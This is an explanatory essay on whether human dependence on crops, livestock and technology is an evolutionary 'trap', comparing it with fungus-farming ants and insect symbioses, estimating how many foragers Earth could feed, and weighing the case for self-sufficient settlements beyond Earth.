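# Dependence on domesticated species and technology as a trap, and the case for settling other worlds

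## What counts as dependence, a trap and a way back

Nearly everyone alive eats food from domesticated organisms, meaning plants, animals, fungi and microbes that have changed over generations under a farming species' care. Growing, moving and preserving that food takes machines, fuel and electricity. Some writers call this arrangement a trap because people entered it for its benefits and can no longer leave. They warn that a large enough shock could make it collapse while most people still rely on it. Others think the greater weakness is that all humans live on one planet. They want settlements on other worlds that could survive without Earth, as insurance against extinction. Both positions depend on what people cannot do without, and such needs differ greatly, as a leafcutter ant colony and a modern city show.

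Leafcutter ants live in the American tropics. They cut leaves and carry them home to grow a fungus in chambers of the nest. The fungus digests the leaves and the ants eat the fungus. According to *Ammonia Production by Streptomyces Symbionts of Acromyrmex Leaf-Cutting Ants*, the whole colony depends on this garden to survive, and several moulds can devastate it. A colony without its fungus starves, though probably not all at once, because the adults also get energy from sap that foragers drink from the leaves they cut (Richard and Errard 2009, *Hygienic Behavior, Liquid-Foraging, and Trophallaxis in the Leaf-Cutting Ants*). The larvae are more vulnerable because workers raise them on nutrient-rich swellings that the fungus grows (*The fungus Escovopsis*), and sap is a poor substitute for these.

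Londoners would starve too if deliveries stopped for long. About 72 hours' worth of food is in the city at any time, and 99 per cent of its food comes from outside, according to the Food Systems Transformation Group's *Enhancing the resilience of London's food systems* (2022). But Londoners can eat almost anything people grow anywhere, and some of them could leave. Their dependence comes from how many of them live in one place and how food reaches them, while the ants' dependence is part of their biology. Partners in such relationships often lose the genes for whatever the other side supplies.

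### Dependence and fragility

Biologists call a dependence obligate when an organism cannot survive or reproduce without the thing it depends on, and facultative when that thing is useful but the organism can do without it. Dependence can also be one-sided, as *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* stresses. A parasite needs its host, but the host does better alone. Ants that farm by simpler methods need their fungus, but the fungus can live outside the nest. The leafcutter ants' fungus cannot, so the dependence is obligate on both sides.

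Dependence differs from fragility, which is the tendency of a whole system to fail when one part fails or a shock arrives. New York's shops, restaurants and other outlets hold four to five days of food on average and rely on continuous deliveries, according to the study that New York City (2016) commissioned, so the city depends on its supply about as tightly as London does. Yet losing a distributor would hardly matter, because no distributor or hub has more than a 15 per cent share and the others can often fill the gap. The same study found that four bridges and two tunnels carry more than half of the food, so losing several of those crossings at once might matter a great deal. The number of days' stock on the shelves is the same in either case.

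Experience at the national scale is similar. The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) found that Britain kept food available through COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and the 2025 cyber-attacks on retailers, mostly without material government intervention, because businesses could switch suppliers quickly. It also concluded that a long preference for efficiency had left the supply chain more vulnerable, and that no catastrophic event had yet tested it. This is decent evidence that British food supply can withstand shocks of the size seen so far, but weak evidence about how it would cope with a national power outage. The last national exercise to test food supply against a catastrophe, in 2023, found limits in the government's preparations.

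When a system fails, the result may be collapse or extinction. Collapse is a large, lasting loss of population and organised society that leaves survivors. Extinction is the death of every member of the species. Recovery is the return of a collapse's survivors to farming, and then to industry. A hedge lowers the chance of losing everything without preventing the loss of a part. For example, a farmer who stores seed in two barns is less likely to lose all of it, though each barn is as likely to burn as before. A refuge, a protected place on Earth or off it meant to keep a group alive through a catastrophe, is a hedge.

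### From evolutionary traps to Anthropocene traps

"Trap" is a technical term in ecology. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how animals act on cues, such as a certain light, smell or landscape, that used to go with food, safety or a good nesting site. When people suddenly alter the environment, the cue remains but no longer leads to the good outcome. An animal that keeps responding as its ancestors did survives or reproduces less well. Insects that fly to electric lamps are in such a trap, as are seabirds that swallow floating plastic as if it were plankton. If a species' numbers fall below a critical size before it adapts, it can go extinct.

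Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to human societies in *Evolution of the polycrisis* (a "polycrisis" is several entangled global crises). Because human behaviour passes on through culture as well as genes, they measured harm by human well-being instead of biological fitness. They also set three criteria. The process must have begun as something adaptive, it must harm well-being at the global level or plausibly do so in future, and it must include a mechanism that makes escape harder once it has started to operate.

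That last criterion, together with harm, is most of what separates a trap from a mere dependence. A trap is a state that was advantageous to enter, is difficult or impossible to leave, and exposes those in it to harm. *Mutualistic interactions between ants and fungi* dates the start of fungus farming by leafcutters' ancestors to around 60 million years ago, and some of their descendants now live in colonies of millions. A single colony can lose everything to a mould, but it would be odd to call the lineage trapped. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are on the list of traps even though nobody physically needs them, because societies have found them very hard to get rid of.

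Obligate dependence may still make a trap more likely. Pauli, Oña and colleagues (2022), in *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, worked with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each unable to make an amino acid that the other provided. They grew the pairs under rising doses of antibiotics, alongside single strains that received the amino acid in their medium. The interdependent bacteria were generally less able to adapt. Bacteria adapt through mutation, though, while people mostly adapt by changing what they do, so the result is only suggestive for human societies.

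Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues identified 14 traps and sorted them into three families. Two families come from self-reinforcing loops. The third, the structural traps, are by-products of the speed and connectedness those loops create.

| Family | How it arises | Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Larger groups specialise, grow and need more resources, which they get through conflict or wider cooperation; cooperation makes the groups larger still | Simplification, growth for its own sake, overshoot of environmental limits, division, contagion |
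| Technology | New tools cause new problems, which people solve with more tools; each invention is also a part for the next | Infrastructure lock-in, chemical pollution, existential technology, technological autonomy, misinformation |
| Structural | Conditions change faster than people learn about them, and consequences fall far from their causes | Short-termism, overconsumption, disconnection from the biosphere, loss of local social capital |

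On this model, each trap has four phases. An innovation starts a new path, its use spreads worldwide, distance and complexity hide the early damage, and a trapping mechanism sets in. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a guide for general readers, illustrates this with antibiotics. Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, hospitals and livestock farms came to rely on new drug classes from the 1950s, resistance then spread faster than monitoring could detect it, and medicine now depends on the drugs working.

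The trapping mechanisms fall into five types. A system may have lost the variety it needs to adapt, which the paper calls a constraint. Rival states or firms may each do better by not changing course. An ecosystem may have crossed a tipping point, after which reversing the shift takes a bigger change than the one that caused it. A technology may be permanent, in the sense that the knowledge of how to make it is rarely lost everywhere. Cause and effect may be so far apart, in space or time, that those who could act do not notice.

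The paper rates 12 of the 14 traps as possibly in the final phase, but four of those 12 may only have reached the masking phase. Globaia's guide states that 93 per cent of the interactions between traps are amplifying, which appears to be the share among pairs with any effect on each other. Across all 182 pairs, 45 per cent are amplifying, 3 per cent are dampening and the rest are neutral. Three of the co-authors made the ratings, with input from the others, on a list that grew out of suggestions from ten of the co-authors. The paper describes the exercise as a first step and invites scrutiny. It seems best treated as a useful vocabulary, with numbers that record expert opinion.

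Dependence on domesticated species is not one of the 14 traps. Agriculture appears in the paper as one of the old transitions that started the growth loop, and the nearest entries are simplification, which covers the risks of uniform farming, and infrastructure lock-in. Anyone who calls domestication a trap therefore has to show that it meets the criteria, because the paper's ratings do not establish this.

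### Three meanings of "irreversible"

"Resilience" is a slippery word, and the Food Systems Transformation Group dealt with it by asking resilience of what, to what, from whose perspective and over what time. "Irreversible" needs similar treatment. A change is reversible for some unit (a species, a population, a civilisation), within some span of time and at some cost. Applied to farming and machines, that gives three questions:

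1. Can the species live without them?
2. Can the present population live without them?
3. Could a civilisation give them up and later regain them?

Humans as a species could very probably survive without farming. *Evidence that the domesticated fungus Leucoagaricus gongylophorus recycles its cytoplasmic contents* dates the start of farming to some 10,000 years ago, and humans are far older than that. The main caution is that early foragers had skills and wild land that most people now lack.

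For the present population, the answer is no. According to *How much food is there*, if food production stopped everywhere, the world would use up its stocks in under a year, even starting from their annual peak. Oceania, the best-supplied region, would run out within three years.

These answers can both be true. Let K be the number of people who could live by foraging (the equivalent number for a leafcutter colony is zero), m the smallest group that can keep itself going over generations, and N the present population, which is above eight billion. The species can live without farming if K is at least m, but the whole population can do so only if K is at least N. If K is between m and N, the species can go back only if the population falls by N − K people. This could happen over several centuries through low birth rates, with nobody starving, but over a single winter it could happen only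 through deaths.

Neither of the other answers settles whether a civilisation could give up farming or industry and later regain it. There is some reason for optimism, since inventions seldom vanish from every human group. Manheim gives a reason for doubt in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. Farms that once ran on paper records now keep their inventories and irrigation controls on remote servers, and people can lose the ability to use the older method. Both could be true, because knowledge could survive in books after people have lost the practical skill. Søgaard Jørgensen is hopeful that people can leave a trap deliberately, with society intact. He says in a notice from the Beijer Institute (2024) that people can break out of dead ends if they build the capacity to act together.

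### The two claims as premises

The trap claim has three premises:

1. Dependence: the present population cannot live without domesticated organisms and the technology that supports them.
2. No way back: once supply begins to fail, people cannot return to a less dependent life fast enough, or without enormous loss.
3. Shock: some event can break supply across much of the world for longer than stocks and substitutes last.

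If all three premises hold, civilisation is exposed to a collapse that a less dependent society would have escaped. The dependence premise is the easiest to accept, given the figures on stocks. The argument relies on the shock premise more than its supporters tend to admit, because people can depend completely on a system that is very hard to break. Manheim defends a strong version of the shock premise, in which indefinite technological development raises fragility until a shock sufficient for complete collapse becomes all but certain. He presents this as a hypothesis and says that it fails if any of its stated assumptions is false. The trap claim requires only a realistic chance of such a shock under present conditions.

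Even so, the conclusion is collapse. As long as some people could live without farming, a person can accept all three premises and still have no reason to expect extinction, which is the danger that the case for settling other worlds is about. That case, the expansion claim, has its own premises:

1. Danger: some event could kill everyone on Earth.
2. Survival: a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere, one that can renew its people, food and equipment with no deliveries from Earth, would live through that event and carry on alone.
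3. Readiness: the settlement reaches that condition before the event happens.

So the settlement lowers the chance of extinction, provided that building it creates no comparable danger. That condition may not hold for migration between stars. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) accepts that spreading out hedges against a single astronomical disaster, but judges the risk of war between long-separated civilisations to be larger.

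The premise about danger requires a catastrophe that leaves no viable groups on Earth. If a few survive, the settlement is not needed to provide survivors, so most disasters that would count as a collapse do not meet this premise. The probabilities of premises 2 and 3 also multiply. A settlement with an even chance of being ready in time, and an even chance of then surviving alone, would prevent only a quarter of the extinctions that would otherwise happen. The odds are worse if the danger is a correlated risk, one that can strike both worlds through a single cause.

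A settlement that merely survived would still be dependent. Mars has nothing to forage, so nobody could live there without crops and machines, just as no leafcutters could live without their fungus. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, therefore counts a population as self-sustaining only if it completes healthy reproductive cycles and renews its equipment and stocks without essential imports.

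He is just as strict about readiness, which he measures by the capacity working at the destination, not by the cargo sent from Earth. He thinks recoverable habitats and pilot plants for using local resources are credible aims for the next 10 to 20 years with sustained investment, but that independence from Earth "cannot yet be dated". Until a settlement is independent, it could survive without Earth only until its scarcest essential supply ran out.

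## How farming species lose the ability to live without their crops

Obligate dependence often begins when a species no longer needs one of its genes. Ants, for example, need the amino acid arginine to build proteins. An ant that makes its own arginine uses a chain of enzymes, each encoded by a gene that mutations can damage. If the ant's food contains little arginine, a mutation that breaks one of these genes weakens the ants that carry it, and natural selection removes it. If the food always contains plenty, the same mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. Biologists call this relaxed selection. Once one enzyme is missing, the others no longer help make arginine, so selection stops protecting their genes and they decay too. A mutation might repair a gene with one fault, but several genes with many faults each will almost never recover, so the species then has to get arginine from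 its food.

Ants without the gene do as well as their ancestors did while the supply from their crop lasts, and are harmed only if it fails. Early in the process, a lineage could still return to its old diet. Later it may not be able to, though the ability did not disappear in any one generation.

### Farming ants and their fungus

About 250 species of ant in the Americas farm fungi, and all depend on it. They descend from one ancestor that hunted and gathered. To find out when its descendants switched to farming, Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues compared more than 2,000 regions of DNA across 475 fungi, built a dated family tree, and combined it with a similar tree for 276 ants (*The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, 2024). Such dating works because differences in DNA build up over time, and fossils of known age show roughly how fast. Branstetter, Ješovnik and colleagues used nine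 fossils to date an earlier tree of the ants alone (*Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture*, 2017).

The 2024 trees date the start of farming to about 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck the Earth. The darkness after the impact interrupted photosynthesis, which killed many species but suited fungi, and ants that could live on fungi would have had food when others starved. Corrie Moreau, an entomologist at Cornell University who did not work on the study, agreed with this account but told CNN (2024) that nobody could prove it without a time machine. Earlier studies had estimated a later start. Branstetter and colleagues put it between 57 and 61 million years ago, and Nygaard, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*, put it at 55 to 60 million, with a margin of error from 44 to 72 million.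 Because the darkness lasted only years, a start even slightly after the impact would need a different explanation.

It is unclear how much farming helped ants at first. Early farming ants seem to have been metabolically less efficient than ants on ordinary diets, and Ted Schultz told Smithsonian Magazine that ants appear to spend as much energy on farming as on hunting and gathering. The benefit may have been a more reliable food supply, because a garden can still yield food when prey is scarce.

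Nygaard and colleagues looked for the genetic consequences by comparing the genomes of seven species of farming ant, five of them newly sequenced, with those of other ants and of the fungi that the farmers grow. The gene for the last enzyme in the arginine chain was missing across the farming ants, which suggests that the earliest farmers had already lost it. The gene for the enzyme before it seems to have been lost later, since several of the genomes still contain fragments of it. Relaxed selection would produce this pattern. But the date of the loss is inferred from only seven of some 250 species.

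The same paper suggests that the loss of arginine synthesis made farming irreversible for the ants. This is plausible but probably only part of the explanation. Nearly all proteins contain arginine, so an ant that went back to hunting would get some from its prey, though it is hard to say whether it would get enough. Many families of genes also shrank when farming began, the ants' digestive enzymes changed to suit fungal cell walls, and the larvae came to live on fungus alone. To return to hunting, the ants would have to reverse several of these changes at about the same time.

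The fungus took much longer to become dependent. For more than 30 million years the ants grew only fungi that could also live wild, as the simpler ant farmers still do. Such fungi interbreed with free-living ones of the same species, which dilutes any change that suits the ants. Schultz and colleagues date full domestication to about 27 million years ago, when seasonally dry habitats spread in South America. Ants that moved into dry country carried their fungus with them, and its wild relatives could not follow. The ancestral habitats in Branstetter and colleagues' tree fit this explanation. It also solves an old puzzle, because it is hard to see how a crop could have become a separate species in a rainforest full of its wild relatives.

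Once isolated, the fungus also lost abilities. Nygaard and colleagues compared it with three free-living fungi, including the common button mushroom, and with a less domesticated crop from another ant. The domesticated fungi had fewer enzymes for breaking down plant matter and lacked a key gene for digesting lignin, the tough material in wood. The genes on either side were still there in the same order, so the missing gene is unlikely to be an error in the data. A fungus that cannot rot wood or litter well has little chance of living alone, and nobody has found these fungi growing apart from ants.

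Even so, the ants depend on farming rather than on one strain of fungus. The leafcutters replaced their crop with a fungus from a related group of farming ants less than 10 million years ago, after the two main leafcutter genera had separated.

### What the absence of reversals proves

Like ants, some beetles and termites farm fungi. Ambrosia beetles, which bore into wood, grow fungi on the walls of their tunnels, and *The evolution of abdominal microbiomes in fungus‐growing ants* dates the oldest of them to about 90 million years ago. A group of African and Asian termites farms a fungus on its own droppings. *Oligocene Termite Nests with In Situ Fungus Gardens* describes 25-million-year-old fossil gardens in Tanzania and uses them to date the origin of termite farming to around 31 million years ago.

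Mueller and Gerardo (2002), in *Fungus-farming insects*, counted nine separate origins of farming among insects (one in ants, one in termites and seven in beetles) and found no sign that any lineage had given it up. They took this as support for the idea, first proposed about people, that the move to farming may be irreversible. A later study with more beetles, *Molecular phylogeny of bark and ambrosia beetles reveals multiple origins*, raised the number of beetle origins to at least ten and also found no reversals. One pair of genera looked like an exception on some versions of the evolutionary tree, but not after researchers sampled more species.

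The lack of reversals among the nine origins of insect farming is stronger evidence than the small count alone would be, because each lineage had tens of millions of years and many branches in which to revert. By Mueller and Gerardo's figures, there are nearly 4,000 living species of farming insects, and none has given up farming. If we counted only the nine origins, reversals could still be fairly common. If each origin had the same chance p of leading to a reversal that biologists could detect, the chance of seeing none in nine would be (1 − p)⁹, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 28 per cent.

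Studies could also miss some reversals. A lineage that stopped farming and then died out would leave no living species to sample. If a lineage reverted very early, an evolutionary tree might wrongly suggest that its relatives took up farming separately.

Mammals that live on ants and termites don't farm, but they also rarely return to a broader diet. *Post K-Pg rise in ant and termite prevalence underlies convergent dietary specialization*, which covers 4,099 mammal species, reports that this diet arose at least 12 times, with one detected reversal. These mammals may have no reason to return, since their food is abundant, or they may find it hard to regain general-purpose teeth and guts. Either explanation could also apply to farming insects, and a family tree can't distinguish between them because it shows only that a return did not happen. Only the missing genes show that a return would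 be difficult, and even they don't show that it is impossible.

### The rabbit hole and the ways out

Many insects carry bacteria inside their cells that make nutrients missing from their diet. Mothers usually pass these bacteria on in the egg. Gordon Bennett and Nancy Moran described these partnerships in 2015 as an evolutionary rabbit hole. The right bacteria let an insect live on sap or blood, which would otherwise starve it, but the insect becomes unable to live without them, and they then deteriorate. The bacteria reproduce without sex, in small populations cut off from other bacteria, so slightly harmful mutations build up, a process geneticists call Muller's ratchet.

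In *Extended genomes*, Hurst (2017) explains that a microbe passed from parent to offspring spreads only if its host survives and reproduces. He counts the leafcutter ants' fungus among these inherited microbes, since a young queen carries a piece of it when she leaves to found a nest.

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, tested whether inherited partnerships produce more dependence. They collected experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants, fungi and worms, in which researchers had removed the bacteria and measured how much worse the host did, for example in survival or number of offspring. Hosts lost 52 per cent of their fitness on average without inherited bacteria, and 21 per cent without bacteria picked up from their surroundings. Losing bacteria that supply food reduced fitness more than losing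 bacteria that defend against enemies (43 against 28 per cent). The largest loss, 61 per cent, came from removing inherited bacteria that supply food.

The leafcutters' partnership has both features, though it lies outside this data set because the partner is a fungus. The pattern has exceptions. Giant tubeworms pick up their bacteria afresh each generation and cannot live without them, while some aphids inherit a defensive bacterium and do well without it. The comparison shows correlation, not cause, and researchers often cannot test the most dependent hosts because their bacteria are so hard to remove. Among 54 partnerships of known age, Fisher and colleagues found no significant link between age and dependence. If that holds more widely, age alone does not make a partnership obligate.

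When a host depends on a partner that is losing its genes, the usual way out is to replace the partner. *Alternative Transmission Patterns in Independently Acquired Nutritional Cosymbionts of Dictyopharidae Planthoppers* (Michalik, Castillo Franco and colleagues, 2021) describes seven species of sap-sucking insect whose ancestors probably took in two kinds of bacteria some 300 million years ago. In the three species whose bacteria the researchers sequenced, each of the old partners has only about 140 protein-coding genes left, but together they still make the ten amino acids that the insects cannot. All seven species also carry a newer bacterium that helps to make B vitamins and has over 1,000 genes where the researchers could count them. Several of the insects acquired theirs independently. In related insects, newer bacteria have taken over an old partner's work entirely.

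Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, studied how such a replacement begins in the saw-toothed grain beetle, which inherits a bacterium that makes a raw material for its hard outer shell. They injected female beetles with a different bacterium, *Sodalis*, which passed to their young in about 94 per cent of cases. *Sodalis* then invaded the organs where the native bacterium lives. Two of the twelve first-generation offspring the team examined had lost the native bacterium, as had all six they examined in the third generation. The native bacterium's gene activity barely changed in response, perhaps because it has too few genes left to respond.

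Some 80 per cent of the untreated beetles survived the 80 days of observation, but almost none of the infected ones did. The infected beetles also had fewer young and paler shells. To replace an old partner successfully, a newcomer must settle in the host, pass reliably to the young, displace the old partner and take over its job. *Sodalis* did the first three but not the last. A single intruder can therefore end an old partnership within a few generations without benefiting the host. This beetle can live without its native bacterium in the laboratory, but a host that needed its partner to survive would probably have died out before the newcomer had time to become useful.

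An insect that replaces its partner still depends on the new one. To end the dependence, it has to acquire the missing genes from another organism or switch to a diet that contains the nutrient. Insects have done both, but rarely.

It is tempting to assume that partners who cannot live apart must be doing each other good. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, show that this does not follow. They model a host and a microbe, or symbiont, that already need each other, and ask what evolution does next. The host's fitness is

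W = e^(αs + δh)

Here s is how much the symbiont gives to the host, h is how well the host extracts resources from the symbiont, and α and δ set how much each matters. Within a host, symbionts that give less reproduce faster, and how much faster depends on a coefficient β. Selection within hosts therefore opposes selection between hosts, which favours symbionts that give more.

The simplest case is the one in which the symbiont's gifts make no difference to the host (α = 0) and mutations are equally likely in either direction. Each site in the symbiont's genome can hold a generous or a selfish variant, and the expected share of generous ones settles at

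p = 1 / (1 + e^(2β(K + 2Nm)))

where K is the number of symbionts per host, N is the number of hosts, and m is the rate at which hosts take in symbionts from elsewhere. Without any selection, p would be one half. With β = 0.001, K = 1,000 and strict inheritance (m = 0), it falls to about 12 per cent. If there are 10,000 hosts and one in ten takes in an outside symbiont each generation, it falls to about 0.25 per cent.

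When the gifts do matter to the host, strict inheritance can align the partners' interests, but only above a critical host population size. The host also evolves to extract more from the symbiont, which often ends in a stalemate that leaves the host no better off than before. The model starts with partners that already need each other, so it doesn't explain how they came to do so. Its results are still consistent with the argument of Hom and Penn (2021), in *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene*, that biologists should measure dependence separately from benefit. They cite cases of "addiction", in which one partner needs the other badly but gains almost nothing from it. A trap, as defined earlier, has to begin with an advantage, and obligate dependence is weak evidence that the dependent species ever had one.

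### How far the comparison fits people

Farming has changed human genes too, but the best-known changes added abilities. Most mammals, including most people, stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Separate mutations that keep the enzyme active into adulthood spread among dairying peoples in Europe and Africa, and today roughly a third of the world's adults can digest fresh milk. Something similar may have happened with starch. People carry different numbers of copies of the gene for amylase, a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva, and populations with a long history of starchy diets have more copies on average. Some of the extra copies are hundreds of thousands of years older than farming, so crops cannot be the whole cause. Neither change makes people dependent on the food it helps them digest, and adults who can digest milk can still live without it.

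People, like the ants, have lost the ability to make a nutrient, but the loss is far older than farming. The ancestors of monkeys and apes lost the ability to make vitamin C tens of millions of years ago, presumably because their food contained plenty. Their descendants must get it from food, but most fresh fruit and many leaves provide enough, so they don't depend on a particular species. Unlike the ants, human adults can still make their own arginine.

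Ten thousand years of farming is also too short for relaxed selection to have caused much gene loss like the ants'. A harmless mutation that spreads to a whole population by chance takes about 4N generations on average, where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of people whose genes reach later generations. Geneticists often use 10,000 for prehistoric humans, which gives 40,000 generations, or about a million years. In a larger population it would take longer. People have farmed for about 1 per cent of that time. Useful mutations spread much faster, which is why the milk gene could become common.

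Cooking is a better candidate for a biological dependence. In 1999 Corinna Koebnick and colleagues published a survey of more than 500 people in Germany who had eaten mostly raw food for several years. About 30 per cent of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating, and a quarter of all the women were underweight, even though they could buy modern fruit and vegetables, which yield more energy than most wild plants. Because the participants chose their diet, the survey cannot rule out other causes, but it suggests that humans may need cooked food, or food processed in some other way, to reproduce normally. If so, the need is older than farming. *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects*, which Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine edited (2021), cites evidence that people cooked tubers at least 170,000 years ago and grass seeds at least 105,000 years ago.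 Foragers also cook, so a need for cooked food would not stop people from giving up farming.

In his chapter of the book, Schultz calls humans facultative farmers, though he thinks modern economies may be nearly as dependent on agriculture as the ants are. He also stresses that people learn to farm, whereas ants inherit the behaviour. Human farmers can take up a new crop within a season and teach their children to grow it, while ants change over evolutionary time. But people can also forget how to farm. A city dweller with a sack of seed would need many lessons to start a garden, which a young leafcutter queen can do without being taught.

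People also farm far more species than ants do. Branstetter and colleagues count over 260 plants, 470 animals and 100 mushroom-forming fungi that humans have domesticated, while an ant colony grows a single clone. Uniform crops are vulnerable to disease, and farming insects work hard to prevent it. They seal off their gardens, monitor them constantly, keep microbes that suppress disease, and occasionally bring in new strains from elsewhere, according to *The evolution of agriculture in insects* (Mueller, Gerardo and colleagues, 2005). The variety of species people farm should make them less vulnerable, but only if it reaches those who need it. *Disease-free monoculture farming by fungus-growing termites* uses Ireland's Great Famine to illustrate the danger of relying on a uniform crop. The world in the 1840s had plenty of crops that potato blight could not infect, but they did not save people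 who lived on potatoes.

Jacobus Boomsma, who has studied farming ants in Panama since the early 1990s, has a more basic objection to the comparison. In his chapter of the same book, he argues that each ant colony commits to one fungus for life. Queens can change fungus while founding a nest, and in two leafcutter species they often take one from another young queen, but the choice is final once workers hatch. Workers are reluctant to accept foreign strains, and their droppings, which fertilise the garden, contain proteins from the resident fungus that unrelated strains cannot readily absorb. Neither partner can then reproduce without the other, so natural selection acts on the pair as a unit. Boomsma thinks it would be just as fair to say that the fungus domesticated the ants.

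Human farmers, by contrast, mix crops, swap them, and grow several in case one fails, and no crop can prevent them from growing others. Boomsma accepts that ant and human farming have interesting similarities in practice, but thinks the term "ant farmers" hides this difference.

He seems right that people have not coevolved with wheat as leafcutters have with their fungus. His argument is weaker support for the claim that farming could never erode human genes. A species can lose the ability to make a nutrient if its diet always supplies that nutrient, even from many different foods, as the ancestors of humans did with vitamin C. People are protected for now mostly because they have not been farming for long. They would struggle to give it up because there are too many of them to feed without it, rather than because of their genes.

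### Crops and livestock without people

Crops have changed much faster than the people who grow them, because farmers choose which seeds to sow. A wild grass scatters its seeds as they ripen. People gathering wild wheat missed the seeds that had already fallen and brought home more from the few plants that held on to theirs. Sowing part of that harvest made such plants more common the next year. Over generations, without anyone planning it, this produced crops that keep their seeds until harvest. Other typical changes were thinner seed coats and seeds that sprout at once instead of waiting in the soil. Archaeological and genetic evidence suggests that the process took more than 1,000 years for wheat and barley, about 3,000 for rice and more than 4,000 for maize.

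Nearly all of these changes are handicaps in the wild, and Schultz thinks that wheat, rice and maize probably could not survive without people. An experiment at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, supports him on wheat. In 1882 its managers fenced off part of a wheat field and left it unharvested and untended. Four years later only a few stunted wheat plants remained among the weeds, and part of the plot is now woodland. The crop might last longer in the dry hills of the Near East, where wild wheat grows. Maize is probably worse off than wheat anywhere, because its kernels stay on the cob inside a tight husk. If a whole cob falls to the ground, the seedlings come up in a clump and choke each other.

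Some crops, however, can still return to the wild. Some populations of weedy rice descend from cultivated rice and have regained the ability to drop their seeds. Feral rye is a persistent weed in parts of western North America, and oilseed rape often sprouts along roadsides, though new spills of seed keep many of those populations going. Johnsongrass, a close relative of sorghum and one of the world's most widespread invasive plants, began as a human food plant. Schultz notes that most crops have kept about as much genetic variety as their wild ancestors, and some still interbreed with them. Both should help a crop readapt to the wild. The leafcutters' fungus has no known wild population of its own kind left to breed with, so it can't readapt in this way.

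Livestock often survive without people better than crops do. Pigs, goats, horses and cattle have all founded lasting wild populations, sometimes from a handful of escaped animals. Australia's dingoes descend from dogs that people brought there more than 3,000 years ago. These animals kept the ability to find food and raise their young. The breeds that people have changed most would struggle in the wild. Broiler chickens grow so fast that their legs and hearts often fail, and merino sheep that nobody shears carry an ever-heavier fleece.

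The species that go wild most easily are not always the ones that feed the most people. A feral plant that drops its seed early is a poor crop, because much of its grain falls before anyone can harvest it. If farming stopped everywhere, wheat and maize would survive mainly as stored seed. Wheat in an ordinary dry store often still sprouts after a few years, but seldom after several decades.

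## Why large farming populations cannot return to foraging

A farming society must keep farming mainly because of the number of people it has to feed, and that number grows like a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction.

A field yields far more food than the same area of wild land because nearly everything that grows in it is edible. Farmers therefore need much less land per person than foragers, though they may work longer for each meal. They also tend to have children closer together because they can wean babies on porridge. Foragers who often move camp have to carry their small children and have few soft foods for weaning, so mothers nurse each child for years. Diamond (1987), in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, puts the usual gap between births at four years for foragers and two for farmers. Wild food also becomes scarcer as farmers clear woodland and hunters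 from the growing villages kill the game. So the population rises while the same land can support fewer foragers.

In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines that ploughing raises a village from 100 people to 110, and asks which ten would volunteer to starve so that the others could go back (passage reproduced on the blog Periodic Outbursts, 2016). At 0.1 per cent growth a year, the village would reach 110 after about 95 years. Couples would need to raise only about 2.05 children to adulthood on average instead of two, so nobody living there would notice the growth. The village could still go back at that point if ten people moved away. But if growth continued at the same rate, the village would have 1,000 people after 2,300 years, and going back would leave 900 of them without food.

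A single household can often return to foraging when its whole village cannot. The forest may have enough game and nuts to feed one family, but if every family forages there, they must all share the same supply.

### How many foragers the Earth could feed

*Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning* estimates that an Earth on which everybody foraged would hold 6.1 million people, give or take 2 million. The estimate comes from a model trained on the population densities that anthropologists have recorded among foraging peoples, and on the climate and geography of the places where they lived. The model was then used to predict densities everywhere else. It yields about 8,330 populations with distinct languages and cultures, averaging about 730 people each. Most would have lived near coasts and in the tropics.

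Diamond's rule of thumb gives a similar total. He writes that foragers seldom exceed one person per ten square miles (26 square kilometres) and that farmers average a hundred times that. At the foragers' density, the Earth's ice-free land, about 130 million square kilometres, would hold 5 million people. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures rest on the same kind of record.

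Observers have documented over 300 foraging societies in the past two centuries, but Zhu (2021) cautions that these people had more complex tools than ancient foragers and were under pressure from their neighbours. Better tools might make estimates based on these societies too high, and the pressure might make them too low. It is also hard to work out from first principles how many foragers a place could feed. Cunningham and colleagues compared 186 pre-industrial societies and found that the link between plant growth and population density differed between foragers, herders and farmers. Among foragers, the length of the growing season seems to matter a great deal. In Zhu's model, people who live where the season is short have to eat mostly meat, and because animals turn only a small part of what they eat into flesh, the same plant growth supports far fewer people.

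This uncertainty is too small to change the answer. Eight billion people is about 1,300 times 6.1 million. Even if the true limit were 150 million, about 25 times higher, it would be less than 2 per cent of the people now alive. The estimates are also for a wild planet, and farmers now use nearly half of the world's habitable land. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, or 2.5 kilograms for each living person, which would feed everyone for a few days.

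Large farming populations have since come to depend on synthetic fertiliser as well. Crops need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air until it is converted into a reactive form such as ammonia. In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber developed a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and Carl Bosch scaled it up for industry. Estimates of the share of people who now depend on the resulting fertiliser mostly fall between 40 and 50 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017). In Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026), the share rises from zero in 1900 to 44 per cent in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. The dataset uses a constant 48 per cent after that, which agrees with a separate estimate of 3.8 billion people for 2019.

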